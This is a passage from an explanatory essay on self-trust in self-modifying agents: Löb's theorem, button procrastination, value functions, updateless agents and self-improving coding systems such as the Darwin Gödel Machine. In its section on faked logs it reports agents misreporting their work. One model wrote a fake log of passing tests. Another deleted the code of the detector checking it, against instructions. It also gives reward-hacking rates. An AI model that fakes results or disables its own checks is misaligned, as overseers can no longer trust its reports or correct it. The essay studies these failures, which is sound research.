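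This freedom prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle returns yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

For the button, let B(i) be the statement "agent i or a later agent presses". Taylor's setup has two rules:

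- agent i must press if B(i+1) has a probability below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes
- B(i) is true if agent i presses or B(i+1) is true

Suppose B(i) had a probability below 1 for some i. By the second rule, B(i+1) can't be more probable than B(i), so its probability would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would give B(i) a probability of 1. This is a contradiction, so every B(i) has probability 1.

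The first rule now places no constraint on the agents. Every agent can press, or every third agent, or none, without contradiction. If nobody presses, B(0) counts as true because B(1) does, B(1) because B(2) does, and so on. These statements are consistent with one another, but they all describe the agents' behavior falsely.

A program that checked whether B(0) is true by searching for an agent that presses would run forever if there were none. The oracle answers without searching, and the rules only require each answer to agree with its neighbours. The agents wait because the oracle's predictions can support one another, even with no unsound theory or nonstandard number involved.

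### A value function with too many solutions

The same structure appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward. Many agents use a value function to estimate how much reward they can still get from each situation. The value of a situation should equal the reward from the best action plus the value of the situation that follows. Richard Bellman made such equations standard in the 1950s.

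Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while waiting gives nothing and leads back to the same situation. If V is the value of standing in front of the button, the equation is

V = max(1, V)

The true value of V is 1, since the agent can press once and get 1. But every number greater than 1 also satisfies the equation.

A common way to find V is to start with a guess and apply the equation repeatedly. A guess of 0 becomes 1 after one update and stays there, but a guess of 5 never changes. An agent that estimates V as 5 prefers waiting to pressing, because it expects a later reward of 5 that doesn't exist.

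If the agent knows that it can never get more than 1, only the correct solution is left. Waiting and pressing are then both worth 1, so an agent that breaks ties towards waiting will wait at every step and collect nothing. This failure is stranger than that of the agent that reasons in T–0, because this agent has no false belief about V. A reward of 1 really is available at every step. The mistake is to assume that an agent will receive the highest value if it always takes an action with that value.

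The equation is even less informative about the plan of always waiting, for which it becomes V = V. Every number satisfies this, although the plan earns 0. This is Taylor's example again, with each B(i) equal to the next.

With a discount of 0.9 per step, the equation becomes

V = max(1, 0.9V)

If V were greater than 1, it would have to equal 0.9V, which is impossible for a positive number. So V is 1. A guess of 5 now falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 at the sixteenth update. Waiting is worth 0.9 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses. For the plan of always waiting, the only solution to V = 0.9V is 0, which is the correct value.

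This assumes that V is the same number at every step. If the estimate can change over time, it could grow by a ninth at each step and still satisfy the discounted equation. A limit on the possible reward rules this out, because an estimate growing at that rate would eventually exceed any limit.

### Keeping value and collecting it

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage had described the underlying mistake by 1965, in their work on gambling. They called a strategy thrifty if it never gives up any of the value still available to the gambler, and equalizing if, roughly, the gambler eventually collects the value the strategy has kept available. They proved that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is both. The agent that always waits is thrifty, since a reward of 1 is still available after a million steps, but it isn't equalizing, because it never collects the reward.

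Comparing each step with the next shows only whether an agent is thrifty, not whether it will eventually collect the reward. If rewards are discounted and bounded, thrift is enough, because the value left after t steps shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a thrifty agent must have collected nearly all of the value by then. Without discounting, the agent needs another reason to believe that it will eventually collect.

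Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis found one such reason in 1991 for stochastic shortest-path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A policy is "proper" if it is certain to reach the goal from every starting point, and "improper" otherwise. They assumed that a proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting point. The equation for the lowest cost then has exactly one solution, and an agent that uses it to pick the best action reaches the goal. The button problem violates the second assumption because waiting forever is an improper policy with zero cost.

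People who verify randomised systems by computer meet the same difficulty when they calculate the highest chance of reaching some target state. An end component is a set of states in which a controller can keep the system forever. Inside one, the equations can have many solutions, and an action that attains the highest value may loop forever without reaching the target. One standard repair is to merge each end component into a single state and delete the actions that only lead back into it. Standing in front of the button is an end component with a single state, so the repair deletes the action of waiting and the agent has to press.

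To do this, the software needs a complete map of the states and the actions that connect them. An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't make this map in advance.

Fallenstein instead suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to the goal's value. Mathematicians would call such a goal continuous. The undiscounted button goal isn't continuous, because for the first million steps a line of agents that presses at step 1,000,001 looks just like one that never presses, yet the first is worth 1 and the second 0. Taylor's expectation that discounting agents would behave optimally relies on this same condition, which has the same drawback that the far future can no longer matter much.

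### What breaks the tie

A small fixed penalty for delay is enough to make the agent press. If each step of waiting lowers the payoff by a millionth, the equation becomes V = max(1, V − 0.000001), whose only solution is V = 1. Waiting is then worth 0.999999 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses. As we saw, a fixed chance of shutdown works like a discount.

Penalties for waiting that shrink over time are less reliable. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for the first step, 0.005 for the next, 0.0025 for the one after, and so on. An agent with the correct values presses at once, because waiting is worth only 0.99. But an agent might estimate its value as 1.98 now, 1.99 at the next step, 1.995 after that, and so on towards 2. Each estimate equals the next one minus the penalty for waiting, so the estimates satisfy the equation. This agent never presses, and its total penalty approaches 0.02.

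There are two separate problems, the false solutions and the tie at the true one. Knowing that the reward is at most 1 removes only the false solutions, and a shrinking penalty breaks only the tie. An agent with both this knowledge and the penalty presses the button.

Noise in the successors' choices can also help, but how it helps depends on what an error leads to. If the next agent might break the button by accident, the present agent has a strict reason to press it, just as it would if there were a risk of shutdown.

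There may be no such reason if a slip only means that an agent waits when it meant to press, or presses when it meant to wait. In one common model of noisy choice, an agent usually takes the better action but is equally likely to take either of two equally good ones. In an endless line of such agents, one is certain to press eventually, so waiting is still worth 1 and the tie remains. But the tie is now harmless, because each agent presses half of the time and it takes only two agents, on average, for the button to be pressed.

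Even agents that break every tie in favor of waiting will eventually press the button if they slip and press it by accident often enough. With a one in a thousand chance of a slip at each step, this takes about 1,000 steps on average. But it may never happen if each agent builds a successor that is more reliable than itself. If the chances of a slip for successive agents are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that no agent ever presses. Self-improvement would normally make slips rarer, so it is unwise to rely on them.

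### Which agents escape Löb's theorem?

Changing from proofs to probabilities is not the only way to avoid Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, works with ordinary belief and asks which of its usual rules the theorem depends on. There are four ingredients:

- the language contains sentences that refer to themselves
- an agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ
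- the agent believes every theorem of the logic
- whatever the agent believes, it believes that it believes

The last of these is positive introspection. PA has a counterpart, because whenever it proves something, it can also prove that the proof exists. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief have positive introspection too. Ahrenbach shows that if such a logic also allows self-reference and assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, it implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

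Ahrenbach's remedy is to replace positive introspection with a weaker rule, that an agent believes p only if its other beliefs leave open that it knows p. An agent may still believe "if I believe p, then p is true", and Ahrenbach describes a small model in which one believes this without believing p. With positive introspection, it would have to believe p, by Löb's theorem.

This fits people better than programs. People often don't know what they believe, but a program that can search its own memory can usually confirm that it holds a given belief, which is close to positive introspection.

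Even without introspection, the part of the logic that deals with knowledge is inconsistent if sentences about knowledge may refer to themselves, as Ahrenbach thinks they should. Ahrenbach keeps the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent knows every theorem. The contradiction comes from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it, and the sentence is true. But we have just proved the sentence, so it is a theorem and the agent does know it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960, also without using introspection.

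The part about belief avoids this contradiction, but a theorem Vann McGee proved in 1985 brings back the kind of error we found in T–0. The theorem needs arithmetic and the additional rule that an agent which believes every instance of a general statement also believes the statement itself. Consider the endless list "the agent believes S", "the agent believes that it believes S", and so on, where S is the sentence "some entry in this list is false".

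Suppose S were false, so that every entry was true. The agent would believe S, by the first entry, and would believe each entry in the list, by the others. It would then believe, by the extra rule, that all the entries are true, which amounts to believing that S is false. Its beliefs would be inconsistent, which the logic forbids, so S is a theorem. The agent therefore believes S, and believes that it believes S, and the logic proves every entry in turn. The logic also proves that some entry is false, and such an entry could only stand at a nonstandard place in the list.

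The button argument doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. It requires agent 0 to trust agent 1's beliefs, but agent 0 doesn't have to know its own beliefs. An agent that uses a Löb-safe logic and trusts its successor this much will wait, as the others did.

### Agents with no wish to modify themselves

*Understanding Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, uses "trust" in a different sense from the one used so far. In this sense, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it when it has the chance. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they prove that certain agents trust themselves in this sense. Later work cites this result as DHR25.

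The agents are updateless, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything about their situation. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates its beliefs in the ordinary way will refuse to pay once it has seen heads, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it already pays after heads.

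The theorem is that an updateless agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself so that it will later be forced to do x. By assumption, this is worth the same as leaving its code alone and later doing x, which can't be worth more than leaving its code alone and later doing whatever is best. The agent expects its later self to choose something at least as good as that. So rewriting is never worth more than leaving its code alone.

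The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best choice available, without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they consider the assumption rather strong.

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens it by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to some amount ε. The agent then prefers self-modification by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify the error. For agents that learn over many rounds, the average error falls to zero if their learning meets certain conditions. In one version of the result, the agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It can do this safely because it learns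 the value of a modification by acting as if it had made the change.

An agent's average error can fall to zero even if it never stops making bad mistakes. For example, it could be badly wrong only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 20 times in its first million rounds. A low average error therefore doesn't rule out an irreversible change to the agent's code, which a single bad mistake could cause.

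"Does not strictly prefer" also allows ties. These are usually harmless, since the agent loses nothing by either choice if rewriting and not rewriting really are worth the same. The follow-up notes that ties lose no value, but in its setting each round brings a reward that the agent can observe. The button gives no reward until somebody presses it, so a tie at every step loses the whole reward.

An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once avoids this loss because it compares "always wait", which is worth 0, with "press now", which is worth 1. An updateless agent that chooses a response to each observation separately also avoids the loss if every step looks the same to it, because choosing to wait at one step then means choosing to wait at every step.

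If that second agent has a clock, however, each step becomes a separate decision. Demski and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent presses a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it knows which round it is in and expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too, and gets $5 instead of $10.

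With the original button and a clock, suppose the agent believes that each of its later selves has an independent 50% chance of pressing. It is then certain that one of them will press, so waiting and pressing are both worth 1. If it breaks the tie by waiting and never revises that belief, it waits for ever. Yet it has no strict preference for modifying itself, because forcing its next self to press would also be worth 1. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold for an agent that never presses the button.

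The theorem doesn't cover endless postponement. It assumes that a self-modification changes the response to only one observation and can't force another self-modification, which excludes chains of them. Demski and colleagues expect that one could relax this restriction a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether an infinite chain of modifications was a good idea, because it will never see the result.

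A sequel drops a different assumption, that self-modifications are a special class of actions that always work and have known effects. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the sequel has the agent assign every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. In the button example, if such a disruption could stop a later self from pressing, waiting would be worth slightly less than 1. That would break the tie, and the agent would press.

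## Does any of this bear on AI systems that learn?

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model's outputs scored well. The model doesn't search for a proof before it acts, and nobody has found a set of axioms among the weights or a mechanism for accepting a successor's theorems.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the Löbian obstacle as a sign of confusion about what a self-modifying agent should do even with unlimited computing power, as Yudkowsky's comparison with chess suggests. They did not expect it to prevent anyone from building AI. Fallenstein and Soares concede that agents which reason about their surroundings in formal logic are unrealistic, but give two reasons for studying them. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical world, and they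 thought a self-improving AI would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of a later version's code. Second, they expected similar problems to arise without proofs, as had already happened with Christiano's probabilistic logic.

The first reason now covers only part of a typical AI system. An AI agent in 2026 is usually a language model surrounded by ordinary code that gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls when it is called again. Logic suits that code, but it doesn't obviously suit the model's weights, because for most of the properties people care about, such as honesty, nobody knows how to write down the statement a proof would have to establish.

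### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the self-improving design closest to the agents in the theory. It looks for provably useful rewrites of its own code while it works on its tasks, and a rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs. According to *Goedel Machines*, the machine changes its utility function only if it can prove that the change is useful under its current one. It ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful.

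Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle also applies to this machine. In their terms, it is an agent whose fallback is to remain unchanged.

The machine also has a stranger problem, because it must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, it could find a valid proof in favour of any policy, and if its suggester happened to propose the best possible one, the machine would adopt it. Since the machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, it can't rule out this case, so it can't prove that any rewrite beats doing nothing.

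Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may confuse a coding agent whose model learned to work with different tools, even if the tool seems clearly useful.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never change, so the agent can only improve the code around them. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

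- it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children
- the parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature
- the parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child
- a fixed program tests the child on coding tasks
- the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the original when both used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0%.

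A child doesn't have to be better than its parent to join the archive. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent, but the search found a better agent further down that branch. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder.

Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for the Darwin Gödel Machine because the parent never has to conclude that its child will act well. The parent builds the child inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the child can affect, and a program written by someone else tests the child. The agents in the theory had to approve a successor before building it because building it might be irreversible, whereas a bad successor in the Darwin Gödel Machine wastes some computing time.

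However, a test only measures how an agent performs on the tasks it includes. Zhang and colleagues tested their most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. If a change introduces a fault that appears in one task out of 1,000, a 200-task test has about an 82% chance of missing it. A proof that the fault never occurs would cover every task, if the theory is consistent and the description of the program is accurate.

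### Faked logs and missing markers

The system's reported failures are more ordinary than endless delay. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one example, it wrote a log showing that six tests had run in 0.001 seconds and passed, although it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, the fake log became part of the text the model read at later steps, and the model then treated its code as having passed the tests.

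This does resemble misplaced trust between agents. The later step accepts "the tests passed" because an earlier step recorded it, much as agent 0 accepts "somebody will press the button" because agent 1 can prove it. But the trust here is in an earlier step rather than a later agent, and the false belief is much simpler. Whether six tests pass is a question about a finite run, and anyone can answer it by running them. T–0 never proves a false answer to such a question.

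Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix the fault. Their program added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's plain text showed that it had imitated a tool. Agents scored up to 2 for avoiding this. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, for instance by removing the results of tools that hadn't run. Another scored 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found no imitations, although the model could still fake tool calls.

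That agent is closer to the program that met a modified definition of "good" by passing the button to its own copy forever than to an agent that trusts too much. In both cases the check applied its criterion correctly, but the criterion no longer matched what the designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code while the agents modified themselves, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

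*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often agents improve their score without improving the work, which is known as reward hacking. The agents could see a public set of tests, while the researchers held back another set that better represented the real goal. Across three leading models and thousands of attempts, reward hacking occurred in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, where they improve algorithms. These rates are too high to treat a rise in a public score as a substitute for a proof of benefit.

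### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that the link is weak. The measures that two earlier systems used to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually did.

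Their own measure divides the total number of tests that an agent and its descendants have passed by the total number they have taken. Suppose an agent passes 20 tests out of 50, and its two children pass 70 and 60 out of 100 each. The agent's own score is 40%, but its family's is 150 out of 250, or 60%. This measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with later success on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the search that used it found an agent that solved 56.67% of the tasks.

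An agent can now earn credit for what its successors do, which may encourage it to leave the work to them. Wang and colleagues do want to allow some of this. A search might first produce agents that are good at rewriting agents and leave the coding tasks until later. The button agents reasoned in a similar way, but their successors never did the task.

Two features of the search protect it. Its budget is fixed and known from the start, much as the line of 1,000 agents could prove when it would end. An agent also gets credit only for tests that its descendants have already passed. A family that kept preparing for ever would have a poor record, so the search would move to other branches. Agent 0, in contrast, gave full credit for a press based only on a proof that it would happen.

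Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of how good an agent's best descendant will be is enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that any test can be repeated under the same conditions. These assumptions make the problem much easier. The original Gödel machine had only one lifetime, and searching for proofs used up some of it.

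Another successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents edit the procedure they use to look for improvements, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and their accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the gain overstates how much the predictions improved. But when the researchers kept the first improvement procedure throughout, the typical run still scored 0 after the same number of rounds.

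These agents also kept notes on past attempts and tracked their own performance. The improved procedures helped when Zhang and colleagues applied them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In the main experiments, however, the agents couldn't edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

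### When the judges change too

If the tests never change, agents may exhaust them or learn to exploit them, and some tasks have no good automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators improve alongside the agents. For example, an AI reviewer judges papers written by AI writers, while other reviewers compete to replace it.

This raises a problem also found in the formal theory. If each reviewer chose the next, a line of reviewers could approve of one another and all be wrong, much as the statements in Taylor's oracle example were consistent with their neighbours although nobody pressed the button. Iacob and colleagues prevent this by testing every candidate on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A candidate replaces the current reviewer only if it does better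 on these cases. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never mixes judgements made by different standards.

They also calculate how far measurement errors can lower the true score. If every candidate's measured score is within 1 percentage point of its true score, the winner's true score can be at most 2 points below that of the evaluator it replaces. If the system remeasured the current evaluator before each replacement, it could lose 2 points each time, or 40 points over 20 replacements. If it keeps the old measurement, the losses can't add up, because the measured score never falls and always stays within a point of the true one.

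On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, this method produced a coder that passed 82.1% of the tasks held back for the final test, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. The coders still had to pass real software tests, so the changing reviewer was an extra source of guidance. AI writers had no such tests. Their acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI reviewers decided what to accept.

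The fixed cases don't cover everything either. Some reviewers were too lenient towards papers written by AI, so Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its possible replacements for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer equally strict with human and AI authors. But the researchers first had to notice the bias and decide it was a fault.

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that every self-modifying system needs some part that stays fixed while the rest changes. The Gödel machine keeps its standard of proof, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks. The Red Queen version moves the fixed part back a step, from the evaluator to the cases that test the evaluator. Adding more levels would not remove the need for a fixed one, just as starting a finite tower of theories at level 7,000 only delays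 reaching level 0.

### Models that help to build models

In all these experiments the language model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents improved only the code around it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests that agents could also rewrite the scripts that train the model, but leaves this to later work. Models can also take part in ordinary AI development, for instance by writing training code or suggesting experiments.

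Agent 0 reads its successor's code and proves that the successor will act only on certain kinds of proof. But a model that writes training code or chooses experiments can't determine in this way what the next model will do, because that depends on training. People and other models have to find out afterwards by testing the new model and watching how it behaves. Human supervisors and outside evaluators therefore provide some of the assurance that the soundness schema provided in the theory.

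The closest analogue to the button in AI development would be a safety check that each generation of researchers and models leaves to the next, expecting the next to be better at it. Waiting could be sensible if somebody knows which generation must do the check and makes sure it does. But if every generation can give the same reason for waiting, the check may never happen, whether or not anybody reasons in an unsound theory.

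### Where proofs have come in

Formal proof can already handle ordinary code, including the code that surrounds a model. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that a small operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. The proof took experts about 20 person-years. A language model can do some of this kind of work by writing proofs that a fixed program checks.

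This is the arrangement of suggester and verifier that Fallenstein and Soares described, with the model as the suggester. Nobody has to trust the model fully, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whether the error is accidental or deliberate. People still have to make sure that the model has proved the right statement about the right program, which the checker can't do.

The checker verifies one proof at a time, so it never needs the general principle that whatever it accepts is true, and no theory has to prove its own soundness. The trust in the checker comes from the people who rely on the result. A later model can use the same checker for the same reason, so the line of models can continue without its proofs becoming weaker.

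Many of the statements engineers want to prove are also safe in this way. For example, "the seL4 kernel never crashes" is a "never" statement, so engineers could rely on a proof of it even if the checker's theory had the same defect as T–0. A proof that a program always finishes its work would be less secure, because it is a proof that something eventually happens.

The Löbian obstacle does appear if someone wants the checker to verify itself. John Harrison encountered it in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), when he used the proof checker HOL Light to examine a model of its own logical core. He couldn't expect it to prove its full logic consistent, so he proved two related results. HOL Light's ordinary logic proves the consistency of a weaker version without the axiom of infinity, and a stronger version with an extra axiom proves the consistency of the ordinary logic. Each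 proof takes one step down a tower of theories, as the level-7 agent does when it approves a successor at level 6. Engineers accept this because they don't need a million steps.

People use formal logic when they want high confidence in source code, much as Fallenstein and Soares expected self-improving AIs to do. But a proof like the one for seL4 concerns what software does with its inputs. It doesn't show that a successor will reason well about its own successors, which was the kind of statement that caused the trouble.

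### Agents that repeat themselves

Language-model agents sometimes fail to finish a task, and readers may suspect the same cause as in the button example. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of several systems in which language-model agents divide up a task and talk to one another, and sorted the failures into 14 types. About one failure in six was needless repetition of a completed step, and around one in ten came from agents that didn't recognise when to stop.

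An agent that repeats a finished step has probably lost track of what has happened. It isn't relying on a later agent to do the step. An agent that doesn't know when to stop may simply lack a clear description of a finished task. These failures look like procrastination from outside because the agents stay busy and the task isn't done. Self-improving agents also get stuck for ordinary reasons. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier system called SICA ran into repeated errors after it had used 45% of its budget.

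Cemri and colleagues also list missing, incomplete and incorrect checks of the work. In these cases, one agent may accept another's result too readily, but it is usually trusting a report that something has been done, whereas the button agents trusted a prediction that something would be done.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving an agent a task that it can do now or pass on, and varying only what it knows about later steps. An agent that passes the task on because it trusts its successors should do the task itself once it learns that there will be no successor, while an agent that has lost its place will keep repeating itself whatever it learns about the future. The rates that Cemri and colleagues report don't show how often agents pass tasks on out of trust, because they cover only what the agents did, not why.

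Designers often stop loops by limiting the number of steps. This saves money but doesn't guarantee that the task gets done. The line of agents whose power failed after 500 steps also had a limit, and the line failed because no agent took that limit into account. A language-model agent that knows it has ten steps left can at least plan to finish within them.

Training gives learned agents some further protection. If only finished tasks are rewarded and each attempt has a time limit, an agent that always waits earns nothing, so training will discourage waiting. The protection is weaker when training relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward because, as we saw with value functions, an estimate can support itself. It is also weaker for tasks much longer than those in training.

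### How much confidence does a self-modification need?

Researchers disagree about whether the proof-based work is still worth pursuing, and much of the disagreement is about how reliable each change to an AI system has to be.

The case for proof starts from Yudkowsky's point that small risks add up over many changes. Some researchers connected with MIRI imagine a person whose mind runs on a computer and who wants to become far more intelligent through a billion small modifications without losing their values. For a 99% chance of keeping those values through all the changes, the risk from each one must be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Careful human judgement doesn't come near that, and neither does testing, since it would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be reasonably confident of such a low risk. On this view, the person would either give up most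 of the modifications or look for formal proofs.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a bad change is permanent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine the archive still holds the parent, so the search can recover from a bad child. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the agent that deleted the markers had a perfect score. The argument for proof is strongest for changes that nobody can reverse or whose effects nobody would detect. Making fewer, larger changes would also lower the standard each one has to meet.

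Another objection comes from program verification. A self-modifying AI can choose modifications that are easy to reason about. For example, it might group all the situations it could face into a finite number of classes and check what the new code can do in each. It doesn't need a general principle about the soundness of proofs, because it examines the specific change it is considering. Engineers have verified complicated programs, such as the seL4 kernel, without any such principle.

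Defenders of the Löbian research reply that this works only for a successor whose behaviour the builder can follow in detail. The first AI in a long line can't examine the millionth, so it needs a general reason to trust the reasoning of every AI in between. But people may not need a guarantee about the millionth AI before building the second. If they can stop and check after every few generations, the guarantee only has to cover the AIs built before the next check.

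Others would avoid the problem by keeping the top level of the system fixed. A fixed learning algorithm can produce a very capable AI without rewriting itself, and it might be easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that the AI will have a desirable property. Current deep learning roughly fits this description, and so do self-improving systems whose tests and search procedure stay the same.

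Demski doubts that a fixed top level is enough. If nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own views about self-improvement. A theorem about what the learning process produces in the limit may not help, because any interesting system would take too long to reach that limit. If Demski is right, the question of trust between agents arises again at a level the designers didn't intend to create.

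Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach. The results about agents that maximise expected value, such as the 2025 theorem on self-modification, now seem to Demski strong enough to build on, and they rely on devices that look less suspicious. Demski would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property and keeps it through self-modification than make the system prove that each of its actions is safe. Reasoning like Löb's may still help explain how separate agents can cooperate.

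*Abram Demski*, a MATS page about the research Demski supervises in that training programme, explains why tests can't fully replace theory. Intelligent agents can break patterns that have held reliably, and often do so deliberately. A safety technique is therefore only as good as the argument for it, and someone has to keep track of what that argument assumes. Demski starts with the already difficult case of an agent that trusts itself, and hopes to work towards the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI. If the theory succeeds, it should give practical advice to engineers who work on language models. Meanwhile, Demski tries to guess what that advice will be, so that people can test some of it on current systems.
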